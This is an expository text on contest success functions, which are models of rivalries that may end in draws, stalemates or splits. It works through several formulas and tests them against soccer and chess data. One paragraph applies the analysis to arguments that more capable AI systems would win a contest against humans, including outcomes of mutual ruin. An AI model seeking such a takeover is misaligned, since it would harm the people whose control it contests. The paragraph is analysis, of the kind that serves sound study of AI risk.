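# Draws, stalemates and indecisive outcomes in contest models

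## What contest models assume, and what counts as an indecisive outcome

A contest model is a mathematical description of a rivalry in which each side exerts effort to raise its chance of winning a prize. Economists and political scientists apply such models to wars, election campaigns, lawsuits, strikes, patent races and sport, usually to find out how hard the rivals will fight or how much of the prize's value the fighting will use up. The models also bear on whether a far more capable side will win, but most cannot show whether the contest might end without a winner, because they assume that somebody wins.

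### The ratio form

Every contest model is built around a contest success function, a formula that turns the strengths of the rival sides into each side's chance of winning. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya compare it with the production functions of ordinary economics, which turn labour and machines into goods. Unlike those functions, its output is a probability and its inputs work against each other, so more effort by one side lowers the other side's chance.

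Call the stronger side A and the weaker side B. Write F for a side's strength, meaning whatever its effort and capability amount to in the formula, and let the strength ratio R be A's strength divided by B's. In the ratio form, which economists use more than any other version, the odds of winning equal the strength ratio:

A's chance = F(A) / (F(A) + F(B)) = R / (R + 1)

B's chance = 1 / (R + 1)

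If A is three times as strong as B, then R = 3, and A has a 75% chance of winning while B has a 25% chance. These chances depend only on the ratio, so an army of 3,000 facing 1,000 has the same chance of winning as an army of 300 facing 100.

R is the ratio of the two sides' raw capabilities raised to the power m, the decisiveness exponent. With a high m, a modest lead in capability makes victory nearly certain. With an m close to zero, the contest is almost a coin toss, whoever is more capable. A side with three times its rival's capability wins 63% of the time when m = 0.5, 75% when m = 1, and 90% when m = 2. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the Lanchester equations, a set of combat formulas from the First World War, are the extreme case. In them the larger force, after an adjustment for fighting quality, wins with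 certainty, which corresponds to an infinite m.

So if we know that one side is three times as capable as the other, we can infer little about its chance of winning without a value for m, and for a long time there was little evidence for any particular value. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, knew of no empirical estimates of these formulas for conflict. The case for the ratio form rested on theory. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived it from a short list of properties that a reasonable formula should have. The main one is that the contest between two sides should depend only on their own efforts.

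### Why somebody always wins

The two chances add up to (R + 1) / (R + 1), which is 1. The chance of a draw, meaning a contest that ends with no winner, is therefore zero for any value of R or m. Hirshleifer also proposed a rival formula, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. He made the chances sum to one there too, "as is logically required".

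The two sides' probabilities of winning must sum to one only if one side or the other has to win. Later writers have been more open that this is a choice. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say in a parenthesis that they take the probability of an impasse to be zero. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak (2019), in *Contests with draws*, call the standard models "exhaustive" because the whole prize is always awarded. They also note that this is odd for soccer, chess and cricket, whose rules provide for draws, and for wars that leave the parties where they began. Even when neither side makes any effort, the standard models usually assume that one of them wins, each with a 50% chance.

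One derivation of the ratio form shows why it leaves out draws. Suppose that each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and that the better performance wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that if the random factors follow an exponential distribution (small values common, large ones increasingly rare), A beats B with a probability of exactly R / (R + 1). Two numbers drawn from a continuous range are practically never equal, so one side wins, however narrow the gap. To allow draws, a modeller has to add a rule that a narrow lead does not count as a win.

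When a model assumes that A's and B's chances of winning sum to one, "B will almost certainly not win" means the same as "A will almost certainly win". If a third outcome is possible, B may be almost certain not to win even though A is not almost certain to win.

### Four ways for nobody to win

In everyday speech "nobody won" covers at least four situations:

- In a draw the contest is over and has no winner. A soccer match finishes 1–1, and both teams go home with a point.
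- In a stalemate neither side can make further progress, whether or not the fighting goes on. On the Western Front in 1915 the armies attacked repeatedly while the line of trenches scarcely moved.
- In a split each side holds a share of what they are fighting over. Two telephone companies compete for years and end up with 60% and 40% of the customers.
- In ruin for both, the contest destroys the prize or the contestants. Two countries exchange nuclear weapons until neither has a working state.

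Kinds of indecisive outcome can overlap. The fighting in Korea stopped in 1953 with no winner, neither side has been able to change the result since, and each holds part of the peninsula. A lasting stalemate in which each side keeps some of what they fought over is called a partial standoff. Its opposite is a decisive result, in which one side wins completely and the other can no longer contest the outcome. Many victories are not decisive, because a beaten army may return the following year.

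The four outcomes also differ in their value to the sides. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a draw as a battle that leaves the adversaries in the same bargaining position as before. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak give every side a draw prize, which can be worth anything from zero to the value of a win. Neither description fits mutual ruin, which can be worse for both sides than losing. A model of ruin has to include damage from the fighting itself, as Chang and Luo (2017) do in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* by making the amount of destruction part of the model. A formula that gives "no winner" a probability of 40% may therefore not specify whether that outcome is an armistice or mutual ruin.

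### Three ways to put indecision into a model

The most direct way to model draws is to let the two sides' chances of winning sum to less than one and treat the remainder as the chance of a draw. Suppose that 40% of contests end in a draw and that A wins three-quarters of the rest. A's overall chance of winning is then 45% and B's is 15%. A is still three times as likely to win as B, as in the example with R = 3, but A wins less than half of all contests. Modellers disagree about what should determine the chance of a draw. In one family of formulas it falls as the two sides' combined strength grows, and in another it is highest when the sides are evenly matched.

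Another approach keeps the ratio form but interprets its result differently. Hirshleifer noted in 1989 that the result can be either a side's probability of winning an all-or-nothing contest or its share of the prize. On the second reading, R = 3 means that A gets three quarters of the prize and B one quarter, and no one wins outright. He thought the ratio form suited idealised battles, with an undifferentiated battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. Where there are refuges, information is poor and the victor tires or gets distracted, he preferred the difference formula, under which even a side that makes no effort keeps a share. In his worked example, one side values the prize four times as highly as the other, and the side that values it less makes no effort but still keeps 6.7%.

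Such a split may not last, because a side can use what it holds to fight for more. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, concluded that rivals with no ruler above them can keep coexisting only if m is low enough and each has enough income to survive. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, added that success makes further success easier, so one side will probably come to dominate in the long run unless m is fairly low. The share formula describes the division at one time, so a 75–25 split may later become 100–0.

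The remaining method replaces the single contest with a series of battles that may never end. The standard example is a tug-of-war, in which a side wins the war once it has won some fixed number of battles more than its rival. Each defeat cancels an earlier victory, so the series has no upper limit on its length. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as an example of battles that shift local control but rarely decide the war. If a war never ends, the paper's model gives each side half the prize, minus whatever that side spent.

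A contest that could in principle go on forever can still be very likely to end soon, though. Suppose that A always has a 75% chance of winning a battle, and that a lead of two battles wins the war. Each pair of battles ends the war unless each side wins one, which happens 37.5% of the time. Fewer than one war in a hundred is still open after ten battles. A wins 90% of the wars, compared with 75% of single battles, because repetition alone tends to favour the stronger side. Wars between evenly matched sides last longer, but only about 3% are still open after ten battles.

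In this kind of model, a lasting deadlock comes from a change in what the sides do. In *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (Agastya and McAfee, 2006), two players push a front along a line of positions. The player who makes the greater effort in a battle moves the front one step, and equal efforts leave it in place. Winning is several battles away, and both players give less weight to distant gains than to the effort they must make now. If the line is long enough, there is a stretch in the middle where neither finds the next battle worth fighting, so both stop and the front never moves again. Agastya and McAfee call this a draw equilibrium. They assign the unresolved war a payoff of zero, between a positive payoff for winning and a negative one for losing, whereas Deng and colleagues award half the prize.

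*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) combines a series of battles with a split. Political scientists had commonly modelled war as a single costly lottery between victory and defeat, but Slantchev objected that most wars end in a negotiated settlement. In his model, two states take turns proposing how to divide the benefits. Each time one rejects an offer, they can fight another round. The war ends when they agree on a division, even if neither has won.

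### 75% as a chance and 75% as a share

The same formula applies to both readings. To see how far apart they are, suppose the prize is worth 100 and R is 3.

| | 0.75 is A's chance of winning | 0.75 is A's share |
|---|---|---|
| A ends up with | 100 in three cases out of four, otherwise 0 | 75 every time |
| B ends up with | 0 in three cases out of four, otherwise 100 | 25 every time |
| A's average | 75 | 75 |
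| How often one side holds everything | always | never |

Both readings give the same average, so economists often switch between them without comment. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that sides who care only about the average (risk-neutral sides) are indifferent between the readings beforehand, but that the actual outcomes "could be very different". A side that cares about more than the average will not be indifferent. For example, if B needs at least 20 to survive, it always survives under the share reading but perishes three times out of four under the probability reading.

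The probability and share readings differ however lopsided the contest becomes. At R = 99 the formula gives B 1%, which can mean a 1% chance of taking everything and a 99% chance of losing everything, or a 1% share that B keeps for certain. Under the share reading, no finite R produces a decisive result, so that reading rules out conquest as firmly as the usual probability reading rules out draws.

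This matters for arguments about AI takeover, which often infer that AI systems would win because they would be more capable than humans. The ratio form, read as a probability, largely justifies that step, because A's chance of winning approaches 1 as R grows. If a contest can also end without a winner, a large R supports only the weaker claim that humans would be unlikely to win. Whether the AI systems would win then depends on how likely it is that nobody wins, and on whether that becomes less likely as their lead widens. A low chance of AI victory would not by itself be good for humans, since outcomes without a winner include mutual ruin, and a split can leave the weaker side with very little.

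## Contests that can end before anyone wins

Some contests end without a winner because something interrupts them, such as a ceasefire, a deadline or the exhaustion of the people paying for them. The formula that contest economists have used longest for draws fits this kind of ending. It adds one fixed number, the termination constant s, to the bottom of the ratio form:

A's chance = F(A) / (s + F(A) + F(B))

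B's chance = F(B) / (s + F(A) + F(B))

Chance of a draw = s / (s + F(A) + F(B))

If A has strength 3, B has strength 1 and s is 2, then A wins half of the contests, B wins a sixth, and the remaining third end in a draw. A is still three times as likely to win as B, because s cancels when we divide A's chance by B's. If s is zero, there are no draws and the model reduces to the ratio form.

### Three clocks

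The formula comes from a model in which three events can each occur at a random time. A can break through and win, B can break through and win, or an outside event can stop the contest. Whichever happens first settles the outcome.

Suppose that A's clock, B's clock and the outside clock ring at constant rates F(A), F(B) and s. A rate of 3 per year means that the clock has a chance of about 3 in 365 of ringing on any given day, however long it has been silent. The three clocks' chances of ringing are therefore in the same proportion, F(A) : F(B) : s, every day, so whenever the first ring comes, the chance that it is A's equals A's share of the total rate, F(A) / (s + F(A) + F(B)).

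Calculus gives the same result. The chance that no clock has rung by time t is e^(−(s + F(A) + F(B))t). Multiplying this by F(A) and integrating over t from zero to infinity gives A's chance of winning.

The clocks also involve assumptions that are hard to see in the formula alone. A side's progress never accumulates, so an army that has fought for a year is no closer to winning than it was on the first day. A long contest is as likely to end in a draw as a short one. Neither side can slow the other's clock.

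### Loury's patent race

Economists usually trace the formula to Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), which models firms racing to make the same invention. Each firm chooses how much to spend on research. Its completion date is random, but spending more raises its rate of completion, so it tends to finish sooner. The first firm to finish takes the prize and the others get nothing.

Loury's model gives each rival a random finishing time but includes no outside event that can stop the race, so someone always finishes eventually and there is never a draw. The interest rate takes the place of s, the rate at which such an event would occur. Suppose two firms each finish at a rate of 0.1 per year and the interest rate is 5%. Each has an even chance of winning, but the prospect is worth only 0.1 / (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 40% of the prize to each firm today. The remaining 20% of the prize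 is lost to discounting over the time it takes for one of them to finish.

The interest rate can take the place of s because, on average, a prize that loses value at 5% a year is worth as much as a prize that keeps its value but has a 5% yearly risk of vanishing. Later economists used the second interpretation and called the vanished prize a draw. Huremović (2020), in *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation*, takes this version from Nti's 1997 paper and applies it to contests such as lawsuits, which can end in a mistrial, and where mediation by a third party raises the constant. Jia and colleagues describe another version, by Dasgupta and Nti, in which the person awarding the prize keeps it if nobody wins. An awarder who cares little about the prize and mostly wants the contestants to work hard does best to set s at zero.

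### What the formula excludes

Blavatskyy (2010), in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw*, gave the formula a different kind of foundation by deriving it from a short list of axioms, or required properties. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, restates the list more simply, as three conditions.

One assumption is that more effort always raises a side's chance of winning, unless that side is already certain to win. This excludes contests in which the side with greater effort always wins, as in the Lanchester equations, because a side that is far behind in such a contest gains nothing from trying slightly harder.

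Another condition is that the ratio of A's chance to B's must stay the same if both sides multiply their efforts by the same number. This excludes Hirshleifer's difference formula, in which 20 against 10 is a bigger advantage than 2 against 1. It also excludes any strength that a side has before it makes an effort. The chance of a draw can still change with scale, because the condition covers only the ratio. The ratio form meets a stricter condition, under which each side's chance stays the same. Adding this stricter condition to the other axioms would force s to be zero.

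Draw independence, the most restrictive condition, requires that among the contests B does not win, the share A wins depend only on A's effort. In the formula that share is F(A) / (s + F(A)), so with F(A) = 3 and s = 2, A wins three out of every five contests that B does not win, whether B's strength is 1 or 100. B can reduce A's victories only by winning more often. The axiom therefore excludes a defender who has no hope of winning but is very good at not losing, such as a garrison in a strong fortress.

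Together the conditions give the formula, with each side's strength equal to a constant times its effort raised to the power m. Blavatskyy uses 1 in place of s. Jia and colleagues point out that this 1 has no special significance, because multiplying s and both strengths by the same number leaves every chance unchanged. The size of s therefore matters only relative to the strengths, and an s of 2 is large beside strengths of 1 but small beside strengths of 100. They also suggest picturing s as the constant effort of an extra contestant, "Nature", whose victories count as draws. Nature plays the same role as the outside clock.

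### Head starts and required gaps

Yu studies head starts, meaning chances of winning that contestants have without making any effort. The paper replaces the scale condition with one about what effort adds. It measures how much one contestant's effort reduces another's chance of winning, compared with the same contest if the first had made no effort, and requires the ratio of two such effects to stay the same when all contestants scale up their efforts proportionally. This allows for head starts, which are added to the strengths that effort produces.

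Such a contest always has a winner, but it has a contest with draws inside it. Take strengths of 3 and 1 again, and give each side a head start of 1. A's chance is (1 + 3) / 6, or 67%. The same number comes out in two steps. First run the contest with draws, setting s to the sum of the head starts, which is 2: A wins 50%, B wins 17%, and 33% are draws. Then settle the draws by a lottery weighted by the head starts, here a fair coin, and A picks up another 17%. (Yu's proof needs at least three contestants, though the arithmetic works for two.)

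This is useful for conflicts over something that one side already holds. If a draw leaves disputed land with B, B in effect has the whole head start of 2 and ends up with the land half the time, although it wins only one contest in six. Yu also has a version in which part of the constant gives the contestants head starts and the rest creates a chance that nobody gets the prize, as when no bid in an auction reaches the reserve price.

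Hao Jia derived the formula without assuming an outside event. As in the derivation of the ratio form from random performances, each side's performance depends on effort and luck, but a side wins only if it outperforms its rival by more than a fixed gap. With a suitable distribution for the random factors, the chances of winning match those in the formula, and with two sides the required gap takes the place of s. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak note that if a side must instead outperform its rival by some percentage, the result is a different formula, in which evenly matched sides draw equally often at any level of effort.

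### Draws become rarer as the sides grow stronger

A fixed gap, or a fixed rate of interruption, matters less as the contestants get stronger. The chance of a draw depends only on s and on the total F(A) + F(B), and it falls as the total rises. With s = 2:

| A's strength | B's strength | A wins | B wins | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50.0% |
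| 10 | 10 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| 19 | 1 | 86.4% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Two equal sides draw half of their contests when each has strength 1, but only 9% when each has strength 10. How the two sides' combined strength is divided has no effect on draws, so a side 19 times as strong as its rival draws as often as one facing an equal if the total is the same. A wider lead therefore makes draws rarer if A grows stronger, but more common if B grows weaker. If A stays at 1 and B falls from 1 to 0, the share of contests that end in a draw rises from half to two thirds, because A is often too slow to win before the contest is interrupted.

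How quickly draws become rare as the sides get stronger depends on how the contest is interrupted. Loury's race also gives the chance that a firm has won by a given date, so we can work out the effect of a fixed deadline. The chance that nobody has won by time T is e^(−(F(A) + F(B))T). An interruption at rate 2 per year arrives after half a year on average, so we use a deadline of half a year for comparison. Two sides of strength 1 then draw 37% of the time, and two sides of strength 10 draw about once in 22,000 contests, compared with 9% under random interruption. Almost all of that 9% comes from interruptions that arrive very early. Whether the random-interruption formula suits very strong sides therefore depends on whether such early interruptions are realistic.

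### The objection from sport

The link between draws and total strength looks wrong in sport. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak report that Peeters and Szymanski questioned it in 2014, arguing that two teams should draw more often when they have invested similar amounts in talent, not when their combined investment is small. In Peeters and Szymanski's own model of European soccer, a match depends on the ratio of the two wage bills, adjusted for how productively each club uses its players and for luck. If the resulting score falls between two thresholds, the match is a draw. Because the model uses the ratio, doubling both wage bills does not change the chance of a draw.

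But that is an assumption of their model, and their summary figures, which cover more than 23,000 league games in four countries, do not clearly support it. France had the lowest average wage bill, €21.5 million, and the most draws, 30.9%. England had the highest, €40.3 million, and 27.1% draws, a difference in the direction that the formula with s predicts. But Spain had a smaller average bill than England and fewer draws (25.3%), and the four leagues differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. Analysis of individual matches is clearer evidence against the formula. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak cite a 2018 analysis by Yıldızparlak in which two rival formulas, both with draws most likely between equals, fitted soccer results better.

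The evidence from chess is stronger. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, analysed 19,453 tournament games between players whose ratings were at most 200 points apart. For a given rating gap, draws were more common when the players' average rating was higher, especially among the highest-rated players. On the usual rating scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. If two equal players drew half of their games, the formula would therefore predict a draw rate of 9% for two equal players rated 400 points higher, but in reality the rate goes up. Glickman attributes this to strong players making fewer mistakes and being better at neutralising each other's plans.

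Even a formula that ignores the players' total strength fits the chess data poorly. The statistician Davidson proposed such a formula in 1970, with equal players drawing equally often at every level of strength. Glickman had to add a term that makes draws more frequent as the players' average strength rises.

### Which conflicts fit

The formula suits contests in which a side's strength speeds up its own victory without obstructing the other's, and in which the chance of interruption does not depend on how strong the sides are. The clearest case is a research race. If two laboratories are looking for the same vaccine before their funding expires, better equipment for both makes it more likely that one will succeed, and neither can do much to hold the other back. The closest match among wars is a fast-moving one that outsiders stop, such as the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours,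 which ended in less than three weeks with a ceasefire backed by the United States and the Soviet Union. In such a war, the stronger both armies are, the more likely one is to win before a ceasefire.

Draw independence does not suit wars of position. On the Western Front both sides added men and guns for years, and much of what each side added made it harder for the other to break through. In the model, this means each army slowed the other's clock as well as speeding up its own, which draw independence rules out. Chess violates the axiom in the same way.

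The formula may not suit contests that end through exhaustion. It treats s, here the rate of exhaustion, as fixed, but larger armies use up money and lives faster. If s rises in proportion to total strength, scale no longer affects the chance of a draw. For example, if both strengths rise from 1 to 10 and s rises from 2 to 20, the chance of a draw stays at 50%. For wars that end when the sides run out of resources, a fixed s therefore exaggerates how much more decisive a bigger war would be.

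## Draws that are likeliest between equals: victory margins and several fronts

For contests like trench warfare and chess, in which strength also holds the opponent back, a better formula may make draws depend on how close the sides are in strength. In three formulas of this kind, the chance of a draw depends only on the strength ratio R and peaks at R = 1. Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, state formally that this chance must be the same at R = 3 as at R = 1/3, for example, and must rise as R increases to 1 and fall after that.

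### Winning by a margin

An army that inflicts slightly more losses than it suffers has not won the war. In the victory-margin formula, a side wins only if its performance is more than c times its rival's, where the victory margin c is a number above 1. If neither side manages this, the contest is a draw:

A's chance = R / (R + c)

B's chance = 1 / (1 + cR)

Chance of a draw = (c² − 1)R / ((R + c)(1 + cR))

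With R = 3 and c = 2, A wins 60% of contests, B wins 14%, and 26% are draws. With c = 1, there are no draws and the model reduces to the ratio form.

Jia (2012), in *Contests with the Probability of a Draw*, derived the formula from random performances, like the one with the termination constant s, but with a required ratio in place of a fixed gap. The luck in each performance follows an inverse exponential distribution, which is the distribution of 1 divided by a random waiting time of the kind in the three-clocks model. Performance is therefore like speed. Suppose that A's clock rings at rate F(A) and B's at rate F(B), and that a side's performance is 1 divided by the time its clock takes to ring. A wins only if B's clock takes more than c times as long as A's. In other words, A's clock would still have to ring first if it ran c times slower, at rate F(A)/c. The chance of that is

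(F(A)/c) / (F(A)/c + F(B)) = F(A) / (F(A) + cF(B)) = R / (R + c)

To find B's chance of winning, we slow B's clock and leave A's alone, which gives 1 / (1 + cR). The margin handicaps whichever side is trying to win, since we divide that side's strength by c when calculating its chance. Because the handicap falls on a different side in each calculation, the two chances sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance of a draw.

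A's chance of winning is one half when R = c, so if an army needs three times its enemy's strength for an even chance of breaking through, c = 3. The chance of a draw between equals is (c − 1) / (c + 1), so two equal armies draw half the time when c = 3.

Goel and Goyal note that a boxing champion usually keeps the title after a drawn bout. If B is the champion, B keeps the title with probability c / (R + c), which is the ratio form with B's strength multiplied by c. With R = 3 and c = 2, B wins only 14% of the bouts but keeps the title 40% of the time.

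The margin c applies to strengths, and strength is capability raised to the power m. If a side must instead perform 20% better than its rival in raw capability, c equals 1.2^m in Jia's model. Two equal sides then draw 5% of the time when m = 0.5, 18% when m = 2 and 72% when m = 10. When m is high, luck plays little part, so equal sides perform consistently and seldom end up 20% apart. This may partly explain why Glickman found more draws among stronger chess players, who make fewer mistakes, but the model itself does not predict that pattern because it uses a single m for all contestants.

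In contest theory, the idea of a required gap goes back at least to Nalebuff and Stiglitz in 1983, who showed, as Jia and colleagues report, that a competition between workers can work better if a worker wins only by beating the rival's output by a set amount. Rao and Kupper had already published the formula in 1967, for experiments in which judges compare items in pairs and sometimes have no preference. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives their reasoning. A judge estimates the difference between the logarithms of two items' strengths, with some error, and declares a tie if the estimate is closer to zero than a fixed threshold. A fixed gap between logarithms is a fixed ratio between strengths, so the judge's threshold leads to the same formula as Jia's margin.

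Agresti (1992) reports that Rao and Kupper, Davidson, and an earlier pair of statisticians all illustrated their models with the same experiment, which involved 30 secretaries and had little to do with war. But the judge's version offers another reading of c. A contest may end in a draw because whoever decides the outcome cannot tell the two performances apart, even though one side did somewhat better. On this reading, a more careful judge means a smaller c and fewer draws.

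### Winning on every front

A side can also fail to win because it has to succeed in several places at once. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak use the example of two candidates for a promotion, whom an employer compares on two tasks. Each candidate puts the same effort into both tasks. A candidate who prevails in both gets the promotion, and if each prevails in one, the result is a draw. With R = 3, A prevails in each task 75% of the time:

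| | A prevails in task 2 | B prevails in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A prevails in task 1 | A wins: 56.25% | Draw: 18.75% |
| B prevails in task 1 | Draw: 18.75% | B wins: 6.25% |

Draws make up 37.5% of the total. With k tasks, or k fronts in a war, the formula becomes

A's chance = (R / (R + 1))^k

B's chance = (1 / (R + 1))^k

and the remaining contests are draws. On three fronts, an A with R = 3 wins 42% of contests and B wins 1.6%, so more than half are draws. The chance of a draw between equals is 1 − 2^(1−k), which is 50% on two fronts and 75% on three.

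Multiplying the chances assumes that the fronts are independent. If an army that breaks through in the north can then attack the southern defenders from behind, victory on one front makes victory on the other more likely, and draws are rarer than the formula implies. In the extreme case, whoever wins one front wins both, and the model reduces to the ratio form. The formula also assumes the same strength ratio on every front, so neither side can concentrate its forces. It also assumes that a side must win every front to win overall, whereas if two fronts out of three were enough, there would be no draws.

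### Shares of a scarce resource

The fronts exponent k need not be a whole number. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak justify fractional values with an axiom they call weak exhaustivity. It requires the two sides' shares of a scarce resource to sum to 1, rather than their chances of winning. The resource could be possession of the ball in soccer, territory in a war or the jury's attention in a trial.

Each side's chance of winning depends on its share of this resource, but not in proportion. If a soccer team's chance of winning is the square of its share of possession, a team with 60% of possession wins 36% of the time and its opponent wins 16%, so 48% of matches are draws. With 90% of possession, the dominant team wins 81% of the time and only 18% of matches are draws. Draws are most likely when possession is nearly even because each extra minute on the ball adds more to a team's chance of winning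 when the team already has more possession.

Formally, the axiom requires an increasing function r that converts a side's chance of winning into the amount of the resource it controls. The two amounts must add up to the whole stock:

r(A's chance) + r(B's chance) = r(1)

A side's share of the stock must also not depend on the units in which we measure success, so scoring a certain win as 1 or as 100 makes no difference. Only power functions meet this condition, so r raises the chance of winning to the power 1/k, and a side's chance of winning is its share of the resource raised to the power k. If k were below 1, the chances would sum to more than 1, so k must be at least 1.

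With a constant k, a 1% rise in a side's share raises its chance of winning by about k%, whether the share is small or large. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak regard this as a simplification that researchers should test in each application.

In the axiom, the ratio form R / (R + 1) is A's share of something, such as territory, and raising that share to the power k gives A's chance of winning the whole contest.

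For a contest between two sides, though, the axioms do not establish that A's share is R / (R + 1). Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak derive this formula from a further axiom, under which the ratio between two contestants' chances does not depend on anyone else's effort. That axiom restricts nothing unless there are at least three contestants, so with only two, A's share could depend on the efforts in many other ways.

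Another of their axioms, anonymity, requires that if the sides swap efforts, they also swap their chances of winning. This excludes home advantage in soccer and a defender's advantage from knowing the ground, so a modeller who wants to include either has to add it separately.

### Davidson's formula

Davidson's formula does not describe how a draw comes about. It simply gives a draw a weight alongside the two sides' strengths:

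A wins : B wins : draw = R : 1 : v√R

Chance of a draw = v√R / (R + 1 + v√R)

Here v is a positive number that sets how common draws are. With R = 4 and v = 1 the weights are 4, 1 and 2, so A wins 57% of contests, B wins 14% and 29% are draws. Two equal sides draw with probability v / (2 + v), which is one third when v = 1 (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*).

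We can think of the draw as an extra contestant whose strength is v times the geometric mean of the two sides' strengths (the square root of their product). It is like "Nature" in the formula with the termination constant s, except that its strength grows with theirs. Hunter explains that Davidson chose the geometric mean because taking logarithms of the contestants' strengths puts their merits on a linear scale. On that scale, the geometric mean lies halfway between the two sides.

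Under Davidson's formula, A wins a fraction R / (R + 1) of the contests that somebody wins, as in the ratio form. This is also A's chance of eventually winning if the sides replay every draw until somebody wins. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) describes the same procedure for a judge who cannot choose between two items. With R = 3, A's chance of eventually winning is 75% under Davidson's formula, whatever v is, compared with 81% under the victory-margin formula with c = 2 and 90% on two fronts. Requiring a margin or a victory on every front removes a larger proportion of the weaker side's wins than of the stronger side's, while Davidson's draws remove the same proportion from both.

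The square root in Davidson's formula matters most when the gap between the sides is wide. For large R, the chance of a draw is roughly v / √R. With v = 1, it falls from 33% between equals to 9% at R = 100 and 1% at R = 10,000. Increasing R from 100 to 10,000 therefore cuts the chance of a draw only about ninefold, compared with about a hundredfold under the other two formulas. At R = 100, Davidson's formula gives ten draws for every victory by B, so B avoids defeat about one time in ten even though it almost never wins.

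The formula's main attractions are statistical. Firth and colleagues note that a contestant's estimated strength depends on its wins plus half its draws. When every contestant meets every other equally often, ranking them by estimated strength therefore gives the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a draw, whatever the value of v. This is useful for ranking teams, but it gives no reason to think that draws in wars, or in any other contest, become rare as slowly as the square root implies.

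### The test on European soccer

The best direct comparison of these formulas is *An Application of Contest Success Functions for Draws on European Soccer* (Yıldızparlak, 2018), which uses 10,569 matches from the top leagues of England, Spain, Italy, Germany, France, Turkey and Russia, beginning with the 2004–05 season. It measures a team's capability by the average market value of the eleven players in its line-up. The values come from Transfermarkt, a website that estimates them from performance data and the opinions of experts and users. They follow a player's form more closely than wages do, because a contract fixes wages for years.

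Yıldızparlak compared the several-fronts formula, the victory-margin formula and the formula with the termination constant s, but not Davidson's. Each of the three has an exponent m that turns market value into strength, a multiplier for the home team's strength and its own draw parameter. A naive model ignores the teams' values and gives draws a fixed chance of one third. For each model, Yıldızparlak found the parameter values that make the actual results most probable. The log-likelihood measures how probable the results are with those values, and a figure closer to zero means a better fit.

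| Formula | Draw parameter | Exponent m | Home multiplier | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several fronts | k = 1.516 | 0.499 | 1.438 | −10,714 |
| Victory margin | c = 1.895 | 0.575 | 1.520 | −10,715 |
| Termination constant | s = 1.777 | 0.498 | 1.688 | −10,886 |
| Naive model | none | none | not comparable | −11,375 |

The formula with s fits clearly worse than the other two. On average, the several-fronts formula gave the actual result a probability only about 1.6% higher, in relative terms, than the formula with s did, but over 10,569 matches such a difference is very unlikely to be chance. It also appears in each league separately, although the evidence from Spain and Germany is weaker. The several-fronts and victory-margin formulas fit almost equally well, and the difference between them is not statistically significant in any league.

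About a quarter of matches ended in a draw in both England and Turkey, but the formula with s predicts much rarer draws in England if s is the same in both leagues. This is because the line-ups in an average English match were worth more than four times as much as those in an average Turkish match.

The raw averages are less clear. The teams in drawn matches had a combined value about 8% lower than the teams in other matches, which seems to favour the formula with s. But the gap between the teams was also about 19% smaller in drawn matches. Yıldızparlak therefore used a regression to separate the effects of the combined value and the gap. A wider gap made a draw less likely, while the combined value had no significant effect.

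With an exponent of about 0.5, a team's line-up has to be worth four times as much for the team to be twice as strong. Playing at home raises a team's strength by as much as doubling the value of its line-up. The anonymity axiom excludes this kind of advantage.

Yıldızparlak remarks that the estimates of k are very similar to 1.44, the value at which two equal rivals make the greatest effort in the theory of Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak, but the match is loose. The estimates for individual leagues run from 1.43 in Spain to 1.56 in France, and six of the seven are above 1.44. The pooled estimate of 1.516 has a standard error (a measure of its likely sampling error) of only 0.010, which puts it more than seven standard errors above 1.44. Equal teams on neutral ground would draw 26% of the time at k = 1.44 and 30% at k = 1.516.

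A fractional k also shows that a good fit does not confirm the account behind a formula, since a soccer match cannot have one and a half fronts. The victory-margin formula, which involves no fronts, fits just as well. For a home match between teams of equal value, the several-fronts formula with these estimates gives 45% home wins, 29% draws and 26% away wins, and the victory-margin formula gives nearly the same figures. It is therefore hard to tell from match results whether a contest requires a margin or success in several places.

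### From soccer to war

Soccer gives some support for modelling wars of position with a draw formula that depends on the ratio of strengths, because better players, like extra soldiers and guns, help both to attack and to defend. But Yıldızparlak limits the conclusion to sport and warns that results for military conflicts might differ.

The estimated values of k and c do not apply to war, because they partly reflect the rules of soccer. A match lasts ninety minutes and produces few goals, so level scores are common. If matches lasted twice as long, there would probably be fewer draws, and the estimate of k for the same teams would be lower. A war has no fixed length, and its armies can differ in size, whereas each soccer team starts with eleven players.

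We also can't learn much from soccer about very unequal contests. With an exponent of about 0.5, a team worth ten times as much as its opponent is only about 3.2 times as strong, before home advantage. A strength ratio of 100 would require a team worth about ten thousand times as much as its opponent. Glickman's chess games have the same limitation, since the widest rating gap among them also corresponds to a strength ratio of about 3.2.

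The choice of formula makes little difference within that range. Suppose we set Davidson's formula to give equal sides a 30% chance of a draw, close to what the soccer estimates imply for the other two. At R = 3 it gives 27% draws, against 23% or 24% under the other formulas. But at R = 100 it gives about 8%, more than five times the percentage under either of the others. Neither sport has games between sides that unequal, so their results can't show which figure is more accurate.

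## Contests in which a competent defender can always force a draw

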